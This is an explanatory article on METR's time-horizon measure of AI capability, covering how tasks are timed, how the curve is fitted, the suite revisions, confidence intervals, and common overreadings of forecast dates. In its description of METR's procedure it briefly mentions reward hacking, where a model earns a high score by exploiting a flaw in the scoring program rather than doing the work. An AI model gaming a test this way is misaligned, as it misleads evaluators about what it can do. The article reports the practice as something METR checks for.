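# How AI time-horizon results are overread, and how forecast dates depend on the measure chosen

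## What a time horizon is and how METR's chart is made

A time horizon measures how long a task an AI model can handle, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its main figure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model has an estimated 50% chance of completing. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

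METR plots each model's time horizon against the model's release date, and the points rise exponentially. The chart is among the most widely circulated in the field, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". People usually conclude from it that models are improving so fast that they may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The paper behind the chart, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), is more conditional. It says that if its results carry over to real software work, the trend leads within five years to AI systems that can automate many month-long software tasks.

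Kwa and colleagues chose human time because ordinary benchmarks lack a common unit. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and a model's score on it is a percentage that can't be compared with a percentage on another benchmark. Designers also tend to pick problems because current models fail them, and newer models then quickly reach the maximum score. Benchmarks therefore provide no scale for comparing GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with the models of 2025. Richard Ngo had earlier proposed rating AI systems by the time span over which they beat most human experts at most tasks, and METR turned a version of that idea into a measurement. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement that came with the paper, adds an empirical reason. Models seemed to fail more because they could not string many steps together than because they lacked the skill for any single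 step, and human time predicted their success well.

### Choosing tasks and timing people

The first suite, TH1.0, had 170 tasks. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, a collection of software and reasoning tasks that take people from one minute to about 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research-engineering problems that each take about eight hours. METR wrote the remaining 66, called "software atomic actions" (SWAA), to cover tasks shorter than a minute. Each is a single step that takes one to 30 seconds and is easy enough to show differences among models from before 2023.

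The shortest tasks are trivial for a person. In one, the solver picks out the shell script from four file names, which takes about three seconds. In a 56-minute task, the solver gets example files in two formats, works out the rules for converting one to the other, and writes a Python script that applies them. In one of the eight-hour tasks, the solver writes custom graphics processor code for a Python program that tests trades against past data, aiming to make the program 30 times faster while keeping all its functions intact. Kwa and colleagues think that at around one hour, tasks begin to resemble small projects that someone might pay for. Ten-minute tasks correspond to the easiest meaningful steps inside a real project, such as configuring a common open-source package.

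A program scores each attempt at a task, and the written instructions contain what the solver needs, so nobody has to know the history of a codebase or the preferences of a colleague. Each task must also be a single, connected piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which every repair reveals a new fault. Because a model that solves one crossword task will probably solve the next, METR groups similar tasks into families and gives less weight to each task in a large family. It keeps most of the tasks private so that AI developers do not train on them.

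METR then pays people to attempt the tasks. The 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The testers were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the models. According to a blog review, *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, testers were paid extra for speed or success, and an attempt counted as a failure if the tester gave up, submitted a wrong answer or took more than eight hours.

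A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one tester needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of one times four), while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits a measure built on ratios, and a single slow tester distorts it less than the ordinary average.

This procedure can make the human times too short or too long. Only 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, and METR leaves the failures out of the average, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, objects to this and to treating the average as exactly known. METR also warns on the chart's web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that the human times are probably too long for an expert doing equivalent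 work in a regular job, because the testers started each task without prior context. METR suggests picturing a new hire or a freelancer instead. For tasks without a reliable measured time, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check of the task.

### Running the models and fitting the curve

A language model by itself only produces text, so METR places it inside a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools such as a command line and returns the result of each action. METR's staff first test scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six independent times on every task in the main suite, about 1,000 runs in total, and limit the time and the amount of text the model may process in each run. Afterwards they check for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the work, for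 instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Automatic searches and manual checks flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers decide how to rescore them. The evaluation takes at least one or two weeks.

The result is a list of successes and failures on tasks of known human time. METR fits a logistic curve to it, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on the shortest tasks towards near-certain failure on the longest. In symbols:

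log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, in minutes, and p is the probability that the model completes it. The left-hand side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. It is zero when success and failure are equally likely and positive when success is more likely. The term log₂(t) is the number of doublings from one minute to t, so it is three for an eight-minute task. So a is the model's log-odds on a one-minute task, and b is the amount the log-odds drop each time t doubles. Each model has its own a and b, chosen to best fit its record of successes and failures.

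Suppose a hypothetical model has a = 4.2 and b = 0.6. On a one-minute task, its log-odds of success are 4.2, which is a success rate of 98.5%. At the 50% time horizon, p is one half and the log-odds are zero, so 0.6 · log₂(t) = 4.2 and log₂(t) = 7. Seven doublings of one minute make 128 minutes, or a little over two hours.

At the 80% time horizon, the odds of success are 0.8 to 0.2, or four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.386. Solving 1.386 = 4.2 − 0.6 · log₂(t) gives log₂(t) ≈ 4.69, or a human time of about 26 minutes. The same curve predicts that this model would still succeed about 24% of the time on an eight-hour task, which is well beyond the horizon.

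In general, the 50% horizon equals 2 to the power a/b. The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2 to the power 1.386/b, so the ratio between the two depends only on b, the steepness of the curve. With b = 0.6 the factor is about five, and Kwa and colleagues found roughly the same ratio for real models. If a model's success fell off twice as steeply, with b = 1.2, its 50% horizon would be only 2.2 times its 80% horizon.

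Higher reliability levels are harder to measure. The invented model's 99% horizon would be about 38 seconds. Measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and it is hard to measure accurately how long those take humans. A few broken tasks could also change the result substantially. METR gives this kind of difficulty as its reason for not publishing 99% figures.

The method borrows from item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised examinations. Examiners use that theory to estimate the difficulty of each question from test-takers' answers. METR instead sets each task's difficulty beforehand, using the time humans take as a proxy, and estimates only the model's ability. In using this formula, METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a given model by the same amount.

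### Three versions of the task suite

METR has changed the tasks twice since the original paper, chiefly because too few were still hard for the models. In TH1.1, released in January 2026, it added 73 HCAST tasks that had since passed its quality checks and removed 15 tasks, bringing the total from 170 to 228. It also revised 53 of the tasks it kept, changing the definition, the human time or both. METR made most of the removals and revisions because a task's description was confusing, its scoring was faulty, or a model could easily cheat on it.

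The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest, so the upper end of the scale, where the newest models fall, depends mainly on judgment about how long the work would take. At the same time, METR moved its evaluations from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It re-estimated time horizons for 14 of the 33 models that had a TH1.0 figure. It left out the others because they were no longer publicly available, would have needed extensive changes to the scaffold, or had been too far behind the best models of their day to affect the trend.

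METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) already describes the larger suite, TH1.1, as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solved almost all of it and it was hardly useful for telling them apart. In May METR added a notice to the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on a report by the news site The Decoder, attributes this to the fact that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer.

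Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the next version, TH2, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes the additions as tasks with far longer estimated human times and more open-ended tasks, including some that call for judgment. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, whereas the original method used timed attempts for most tasks.

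### The measured horizons

The table follows the record from GPT-2 to the last model that METR added under TH1.1. OpenAI made the GPT models and o3, and Anthropic made the Claude models. A dash in the TH1.0 or TH1.1 column means METR did not rate the model with that suite. The 80% column gives the three values that *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compared on the forum LessWrong when METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.

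| Model | Released | 50% horizon, TH1.0 | 50% horizon, TH1.1 | 80% horizon, TH1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – | |
| GPT-4 (March version) | 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | |
| o3 | 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1 h 26 min | 1 h 41 min | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | 25 minutes |
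| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | – | about 12 hours | |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | – | at least 16 hours | |

The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra works at METR but does not take the figure literally, since the suite has few very long tasks and the estimate's confidence interval is very wide. The entry for Claude Mythos Preview is a lower bound because METR had reached the limit of what TH1.1 could measure.

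Changing the task suite can change a model's measured horizon even when its abilities stay the same. Between the two columns, GPT-5's horizon rose by more than an hour and GPT-4's fell by about a third, so it is safest to compare models within one column. Faisal relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a working week. That figure comes from TH2, which uses mostly estimated human times, and is not a direct continuation of the TH1.1 column.

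### Reading the logarithmic axis

The values in the table run from two seconds to 16 hours, a factof nearly 29,000. On a linear axis 20 centimetres tall with 16 hours at the top, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes would sit about 1.2 centimetres from the bottom, and GPT-2 would be less than a hundredth of a millimetre above zero. Six years of progress would look like a flat line, followed by a spike in 2025 and 2026.

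METR instead uses a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from eight hours to 16. If the same 20-centimetre axis ran from GPT-2 at the bottom to 16 hours at the top, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would sit more than 14 centimetres up, and the points between the two models would be spread out enough for a reader to see a pattern.

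A straight line on such an axis means that the horizon grows exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The doubling time describes the pace of that growth, and the table allows a rough estimate of it. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a factor of 1,680, or between ten and eleven doublings. The two releases were about six years apart, so each doubling took a little under seven months. METR fits its line to all the models that were the best available when they came out, and gets nearly the same result. Its headline finding is that the 50% time horizon of the best AI models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, though its later fits to recent models alone give a shorter doubling time.

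The straight line can mislead a reader who thinks in hours. A doubling from one hour to two takes up the same height on the chart as a doubling from 16 hours to 32, though the first adds one hour of human time and the second adds 16. For the same reason, extending the line by eye implies a larger increase than it appears to. On the 20-centimetre chart, each further centimetre of height multiplies the horizon by about 1.7.

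Equal rises on the chart also need not be equally hard for a model to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the assumption behind the formula on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, using a flexible curve that let the data determine how difficulty for AI rises with human time. Difficulty rose almost in line with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but it hardly rose between about two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models' time horizons passed through most of the two-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so part of the rise in those two years probably took less improvement than the chart suggests. The later rise from one hour to several was outside that easier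 range.

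## What one model's time horizon does and does not say

Early in 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. The confidence interval was wide (5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra), but even an exact figure would not support much of what people infer from it. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the 2025 paper, published a list of common misreadings through METR in January 2026. He stands by the core results but thinks many people draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

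### Human time and running time

A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, so a model with a 12-hour horizon does not necessarily work alone for 12 hours. According to METR, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They take fewer actions, because they often write a program in one go where a person would revise it repeatedly, and they have less to look up. METR does not publish running times because they vary greatly depending on the scaffold and the company hosting the model.

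In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast interview recorded in September 2025, David Rein of METR said that a model attempting one of the longer tasks took some 10 to 50 actions and reasoned at length before each. METR capped the attempt at about eight million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Rein thought such an attempt cost at most a tenth of what a qualified person would charge for the same task.

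Kwa describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. Labour is serial when each step depends on the one before, so adding workers would not speed it up. A model could run for 12 hours and still have a short horizon, for instance if it spent that time retrying a task that takes a person ten minutes.

Human time also leaves out how rare the necessary skill is, because METR times people who already have the right background. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, pointed out that multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, and that solving a simple differential equation takes about as long for someone who knows how, though far fewer people do. Rein replied that METR wants to factor expertise out, since other benchmarks already rank problems by how few people can do them. Models could answer olympiad questions but still struggled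 with errands a little harder than booking a flight. Rein hopes that task length captures this difference by measuring something close to the number of actions a task requires. METR only partly separates task length from expertise. Rein concedes that one of its long tasks, breaking a modified version of an old hashing algorithm, depends more on knowing the right attack than on taking many steps.

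### Success above and below the horizon

A model with a 12-hour horizon can fail tasks much shorter than 12 hours and complete tasks much longer. For example, if it had the same steepness as the invented model in the previous section (b = 0.6), the formula given there predicts that it would complete about 90% of one-hour tasks, 77% of three-hour tasks, 35% of 24-hour tasks and 23% of 48-hour tasks, which are longer than a normal working week.

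These percentages are averages over many tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be very different. METR illustrates this with GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

That pattern matters to anyone who plans to rerun a model after a failure. If the model had a 50% chance of success on each attempt at every task at the horizon, it would succeed at least once 75% of the time in two attempts and 98% in six. With GPT-5's pattern, assuming even odds on the mixed third, those figures fall to 58% and 66%, and more attempts can't raise them above two thirds. The headline figure means that the model's predicted average success rate is 50% across tasks like METR's that take people about 12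 hours.

### Reliability and delegation

A manager also can't hand over every task shorter than 12 hours. Kwa notes that when reliability is critical and a bad result is hard to detect, a task is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Much depends on how hard the result is to check. For code that would take a person 12 hours to write, a cheap attempt with a 50% chance of success is well worth making if a test program can check the result within minutes, but probably not if a person needs ten hours to check it.

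On the illustrative curve, the 12-hour model would reach 90% reliability only on tasks of up to about 57 minutes, and 98% only on tasks of up to about eight minutes. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, did a similar calculation when the best models had horizons of about an hour. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds of success by four, and had cut the horizon to about a quarter. At 99% the odds are about 100 to one, so the horizon would shrink roughly a hundredfold, to less than a minute. Ho calls this a naive extrapolation. Ho thinks real tasks often require a success rate of 95% or higher, but is not sure what the right figure is in general.

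METR's human testers succeeded in only about half of their attempts at one-hour tasks, and Ho considers whether this makes the comparison unfair to the models. Their failure rate is a poor guide to how often professionals fail at work, because many of them failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom, interruptions or a gap in their particular expertise. The pay scheme also encouraged them to guess quickly or give up and move on to a more promising task.

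Splitting a long job into short, reliable pieces doesn't solve the problem either. If it did, Ho remarks, a model that could do every one-second task could run the whole economy. Somebody would still have to divide the work, give each piece the context it needs, and find out which piece caused a fault in the result.

### Why METR cannot measure a 99% horizon

The horizons of a few minutes or less in these calculations come from extending a fitted curve well beyond what the data can support. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, whereas TH1.1 has 228 tasks in total. So many tasks are needed because a model with a true success rate of 99% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent tasks without a failure, so even a perfect score would only just establish that the model was that reliable.

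The tasks must be diverse because a narrow set might omit the kind the model fails at in actual use. They must also be almost free of errors, with far fewer than 1% broken, unfair or wrongly scored. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98%, and METR would have to estimate a 99% horizon of zero for every model.

METR nevertheless expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace, because the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. This similarity is weaker evidence than it appears, because METR calculates both horizons from one curve. The curve's two adjustable numbers determine the horizon at every level of reliability, so results on very long tasks, which the model mostly fails, can change the estimate for shorter tasks, which it mostly completes.

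The effect can be odd. Suppose a test has the same number of tasks at each of six lengths, and a model gets the invented results in the middle column. A new version does better on the longest tasks and the same on the others.

| Human time | Success, old version | Success, new version |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 90% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 72% | 72% |
| 16 hours | 44% | 44% |
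| 64 hours | 19% | 19% |
| 256 hours | 7% | 22% |
| **Fitted 50% horizon** | **12 hours** | **about 15½ hours** |
| **Fitted 80% horizon** | **2 h 25 min** | **about 2 h 8 min** |

The new version does at least as well as the old one at every task length, but its 80% horizon is shorter. The formula can fit the extra successes on 256-hour tasks only by making the whole curve less steep, which lowers the predicted success rate on short tasks.

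Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve that could bend separately at the top and the bottom, provided that success never rises as tasks get longer. METR had not adopted one by January 2026, partly because it had too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters and partly because it wanted a method readers could easily understand. The 80% figure was also something of an afterthought, meant as a check on the main result. A small difference between two models' 80% horizons is therefore poor evidence that one is more dependable than the other on short tasks.

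### From the horizon to automation

A model with a 24-hour horizon would not necessarily let companies automate twice as much work as one with a 12-hour horizon. Kwa argues that the better model may need help from its supervisors half as often, but that its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. If an engineer who used to step in ten times during a project, for 12 minutes each time, now steps in five times for 20 minutes each, supervision falls by a sixth, from two hours to one hour and 40 minutes. The gain also depends on the mix of tasks, and in a job made up mostly of half-hour tasks, the longer horizon may change very little.

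To turn a horizon into a speed-up, a researcher would have to know how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and coding by hand when they do a task of a given length with a given model. Benchmark success rates don't include this information. Kwa suggests collecting it from screen recordings or the logs of programming tools.

A time horizon doesn't measure how much time a model saves people. A more direct approach is to time people as they work with different models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. The researchers randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a later Anthropic model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what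 people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covers a single task and compares only these two models, so it doesn't show how much either one speeds up work compared with using no AI.

### The ordinary work of a professional

METR timed newcomers working from complete instructions, so people are also wrong to take a 12-hour horizon to cover a day and a half of a professional's ordinary work. An employee who already knew the codebase might finish a 12-hour task from the suite much sooner. Conversely, many jobs that take that employee an hour depend on what the team decided last month or what the client will accept, so a capable stranger, human or AI, would fail at them with only a written description.

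Ho gives the example of email. Most emails take far less than an hour to write, and by 2025 models could draft a plausible one faster than anyone, yet people still wrote their own. A reply about a project may depend on an earlier conversation, and advice to a job-seeker may depend on what the writer thinks of the field. It is easy to give a model access to a calendar, but giving it this kind of context might mean routinely recording in-person conversations, which would cause privacy and security problems.

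Goals are also less clear in work outside the suite. Rein told AXRP that a colleague would not call any of METR's tasks messy, because a program scores them all and the instructions state what to do, whereas in real work much of the difficulty lies in deciding what to do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six recent models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee. Horizons also differ greatly between fields. A 12-hour horizon is best compared with the software-related work that a skilled contractor who is new to the project could do in 12 hours from a complete written brief.

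### Horizons of months and years

The comparison with a contractor becomes less helpful as the horizon lengthens. METR counts working hours, so a one-month horizon means 167 hours. A person can work alone from a written brief for 12 hours, but most projects that take people months require them to work with others. They ask questions, get feedback from a manager, and change course when a colleague's part changes. As of January 2026, no task in METR's suite involved repeated exchanges with a person.

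According to Kwa, a three-year horizon could mean that the AI can replace a human on a three-year project if it gets the same feedback from a manager that the human would, or that it can do the whole project with no feedback. These are very different abilities, and Kwa says there is no right answer as to which one it means without tasks that involve such feedback. METR could settle the matter only by choosing which kinds of long tasks to add. Kwa expects that different reasonable choices could produce quite different trends, because METR has never precisely defined the wider population of tasks it draws its suite from.

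The time-horizon scale would stop working for an AI that succeeded more than half the time on tasks of every length. It would have no 50% point, so its horizon would be infinite. Kwa finds it plausible that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas, would have an infinite horizon. Such an AI need not be all-powerful, since it could still fail many individual tasks.

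### What Kwa still defends

Kwa still considers the horizon a sound way to turn benchmark results and data on human times into an intuitive measure of AI capability. The estimates for single models are imprecise, but across models they span several orders of magnitude, which is enough to show how fast models have improved at software and research tasks. Kwa thought the paper's most important numbers were the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the projection, from a straight line on the logarithmic chart, that AI would reach a one-month horizon in 2030, and that the exact horizon of any particular model mattered much less. Despite the objections about email and reliability, Ho also puts more weight on the doubling time than on the current horizon.

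A rough calculation supports this ranking. Kwa says it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. If it was three seconds, the horizon doubled about ten times in the six years to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes, or once every 7.1 months. If it was half a second, the horizon doubled nearly 13 times, or once every 5.7 months. The sixfold difference changes the doubling time by only about a fifth, even when the calculation uses just two models. ErnestScribbler found the same contrast after recalculating the horizons with more realistic uncertainty about human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between testers, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

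Kwa is less sure of the recent part of the trend. Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, pointed out that the human times for most of the longer tasks are estimates. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

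## How far the figure moves with the tasks and the statistical method

Each point on METR's chart is an estimate of one model's horizon, and the slope of the line through the points is an estimate of how fast horizons grow. An error can make the points wrong without affecting the slope. If every human time in the suite were twice as long as it should be, METR would overstate every horizon by a factor of two, but the ratio between any two models' horizons would stay the same, and so would the doubling time. The doubling time changes only when an error is proportionally larger for some models than for others, which usually means larger for long tasks than for short ones.

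### How METR calculates its confidence intervals

METR uses a bootstrap to calculate a 95% confidence interval for each horizon. This method treats the tasks in the suite as a sample from a larger pool and estimates how much the result would vary from sample to sample. Alexander Barry describes the procedure in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a research note for METR. A program draws task families at random from the 80 or so in the suite, putting each one back before the next draw. In a typical round, more than a third of the families are never drawn and others are drawn two or three times. The program then draws tasks within each family, and attempts within each task, in the same way. It fits the curve to the resampled data and records the horizon. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

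The interval therefore covers uncertainty from which tasks METR happened to include. It doesn't cover errors in the human times or from the choice of curve, because the program uses the same times and the same type of curve in every round.

The intervals in the table come from METR's announcement of TH1.1 and from individual published results. The last column shows the upper end of each interval divided by the estimate.

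| Model and suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March version), TH1.0 | 5.4 minutes | 2.5 to 10.3 minutes | 1.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, TH1.0 | 56 minutes | 28 to 94 minutes | 1.7 |
| GPT-5, TH1.0 | 2 h 18 min | 1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, TH1.0 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, TH1.1 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 2.3 |
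| Claude Opus 4.6, TH1.1 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 5.5 |

The interval widened when Claude Opus 4.5 neared the end of the old suite, narrowed when METR added longer tasks, and widened again one model later. METR can locate a 50% point only with tasks that the model often fails, and a saturated suite has few of them. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 98% of attempts at the 82 shortest tasks and 94% of attempts at tasks of 16 minutes to about an hour, so those results barely help locate its horizon. According to Cotra, Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. No task in TH1.1 takes longer than 30 hours, so METR had no results from longer tasks to determine the far end of the curve.

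An invented example shows why the upper end moves much more than the lower one. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks. A logistic curve through those two points crosses 50% at about 12.7 hours. If the success rate on 16-hour tasks were 25%, the curve would cross 50% at about 6.3 hours, and if it were 65%, at about 47 hours. In a suite with ten 16-hour tasks, two fewer or two more successes would change the success rate by that much.

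*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a LessWrong post of April 2026, objects that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously more capable. A METR employee replied that the uncertainty comes largely from the task suite, so differences between models are generally significant even when the intervals are wide. If the suite's two-hour tasks happen to be easy for their length, two models with horizons near two hours will both get inflated figures, but the better model's will still be higher. This argument is safest for models with similar horizons. Unusually easy eight-hour tasks would lengthen Claude Opus 4.6's measured horizon but barely change GPT-4's, because GPT-4 would fail them anyway. The employee agreed that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was too long for METR to measure accurately with TH1.1.

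### The regularization error

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours. On 3 March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours.

The mistake involved regularization, a penalty that statisticians often add to stop a fitted curve from following chance patterns in scarce data. METR's program should have chosen the curve that made the observed successes and failures most probable. Instead it chose the curve with the highest value of

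10 × (fit to the data) − (steepness)²

where the fit is the logarithm of the probability that the curve gives to the observed record. The second term made steep curves costly, so the program accepted a slightly worse fit in return for a shallower one.

A shallower curve lengthens the 50% horizons of strong models and shortens those of weak ones. Most tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the data fix the curve at the short end, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. For a weak model, the data fix the curve at the long end, so a shallower curve moves the 50% point towards shorter tasks. Barry found this pattern when he removed the penalty. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, and the penalty had generally made the 80% horizons too short. METR kept the penalty in its code but made it negligible by raising the multiplier from 10 to 100,000.

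The error lengthened the horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones, so it also made the long-run trend line slightly too steep. The effect was small because a 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, and horizons doubled more than ten times from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone.

### Too few long tasks

The LessWrong user shash42 (2025) pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* that the original suite had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, the range the best models' horizons passed through during 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at just under an hour because it solved none of the six tasks lasting two to four hours. Those six were mostly cybersecurity contests, and shash42 suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model in hacking because of the danger of misuse.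 If so, Anthropic's caution about hacking lowered a figure that many people read as a measure of general ability.

A developer could also lengthen a model's horizon by training it on cybersecurity contests and machine learning exercises, since METR's description of HCAST gives the topic of every task. shash42 doesn't accuse the companies of doing this for the sake of the chart. They have commercial reasons to improve the same skills, so progress on METR's tasks is a poor guide to progress elsewhere.

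shash42 also suspected that the exponential trend followed almost automatically from the logistic curve. Someone who works at METR answered by fitting a deliberately crude straight line to each model's results, and the horizons still grew exponentially. The METR employee traced the trend to two facts about the data. The task lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and the models' overall scores have risen at a roughly steady rate. When each doubling of length contains about the same number of tasks, each equal gain in score carries a model through about the same number of doublings.

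Small gains in score can therefore produce large gains in horizon. A commenter in the same discussion gave overall scores of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. Their TH1.0 horizons were about one and a half hours, two and a quarter hours and nearly five hours, so the horizon roughly tripled as the score rose nine percentage points. A co-author of the 2025 paper replied that METR had deliberately built the suite to span a wide range, and that METR's empirical finding was how regularly success falls as tasks take humans longer. That regularity is evidence, but the slope still depends on which tasks METR chooses for each part of the range.

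The change from TH1.0 to TH1.1 shows how far the doubling time can move with the tasks and the statistical method. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days when METR combined its old figures for models from before 2023 with the new ones. For models since 2023, it fell from 165 days to 131, which raises yearly growth in horizons from between four- and fivefold to nearly sevenfold. For models since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89.

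METR attributes the change mostly to the tasks. The fall in GPT-4's estimate and the rise in GPT-5's made the recent part of the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The new testing software mattered less. On the new tasks, switching from the old software to the new changed GPT-4o's estimate from six minutes to five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 56 to 57, and o3's from 116 to 119. METR also tried the commercial coding tools Claude Code and Codex in place of its own scaffolds and found no significant difference.

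The obvious remedy is to add more long tasks, and *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* asks why METR had added so few. A reply in the discussion estimated that collecting even the incomplete set of human times in HCAST and RE-Bench took several researcher-years, and predicted that the difficulty would grow exponentially with task length. Most jobs of 16 hours or more are also not self-contained, so the tasks METR can build become less like real work as they get longer. METR had made one set of very long tasks, MirrorCode, with Epoch AI, but models had partly saturated it before it was finished, and its tasks were less representative than those already in the suite.

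Most of the human times in TH2, the suite from Kinniment and colleagues, are estimates. Additional long tasks should narrow the bootstrap interval, but the bootstrap does not account for errors in the estimated times, so a narrower interval could make the result look more accurate than it is.

### Objections to the human times

In *Against the METR graph*, written for Transformer, Nathan Witkin considers the data on human completion times so poor that the chart can't be saved. For the 2025 paper, METR had about three successful attempts per task, and the same people often did several tasks. It recruited them mainly through its employees' professional contacts. Witkin argues that such a sample can't show how long a task takes software engineers in general, let alone "humans".

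Witkin also objects that testers were paid by the hour, at $50 to $100, so slow testers earned more. Those who succeeded received a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time on the task, and the fastest received a further bonus at the full rate. Witkin thinks the average tester still gained by slowing down, but the incentive was more mixed. With three testers at $75 an hour and a task that averages four hours, the speed bonus is $300, so a one-in-three chance of winning it is worth $100, while an extra hour of work brings in $75. But a tester with no hope of finishing first did have a reason to go slowly.

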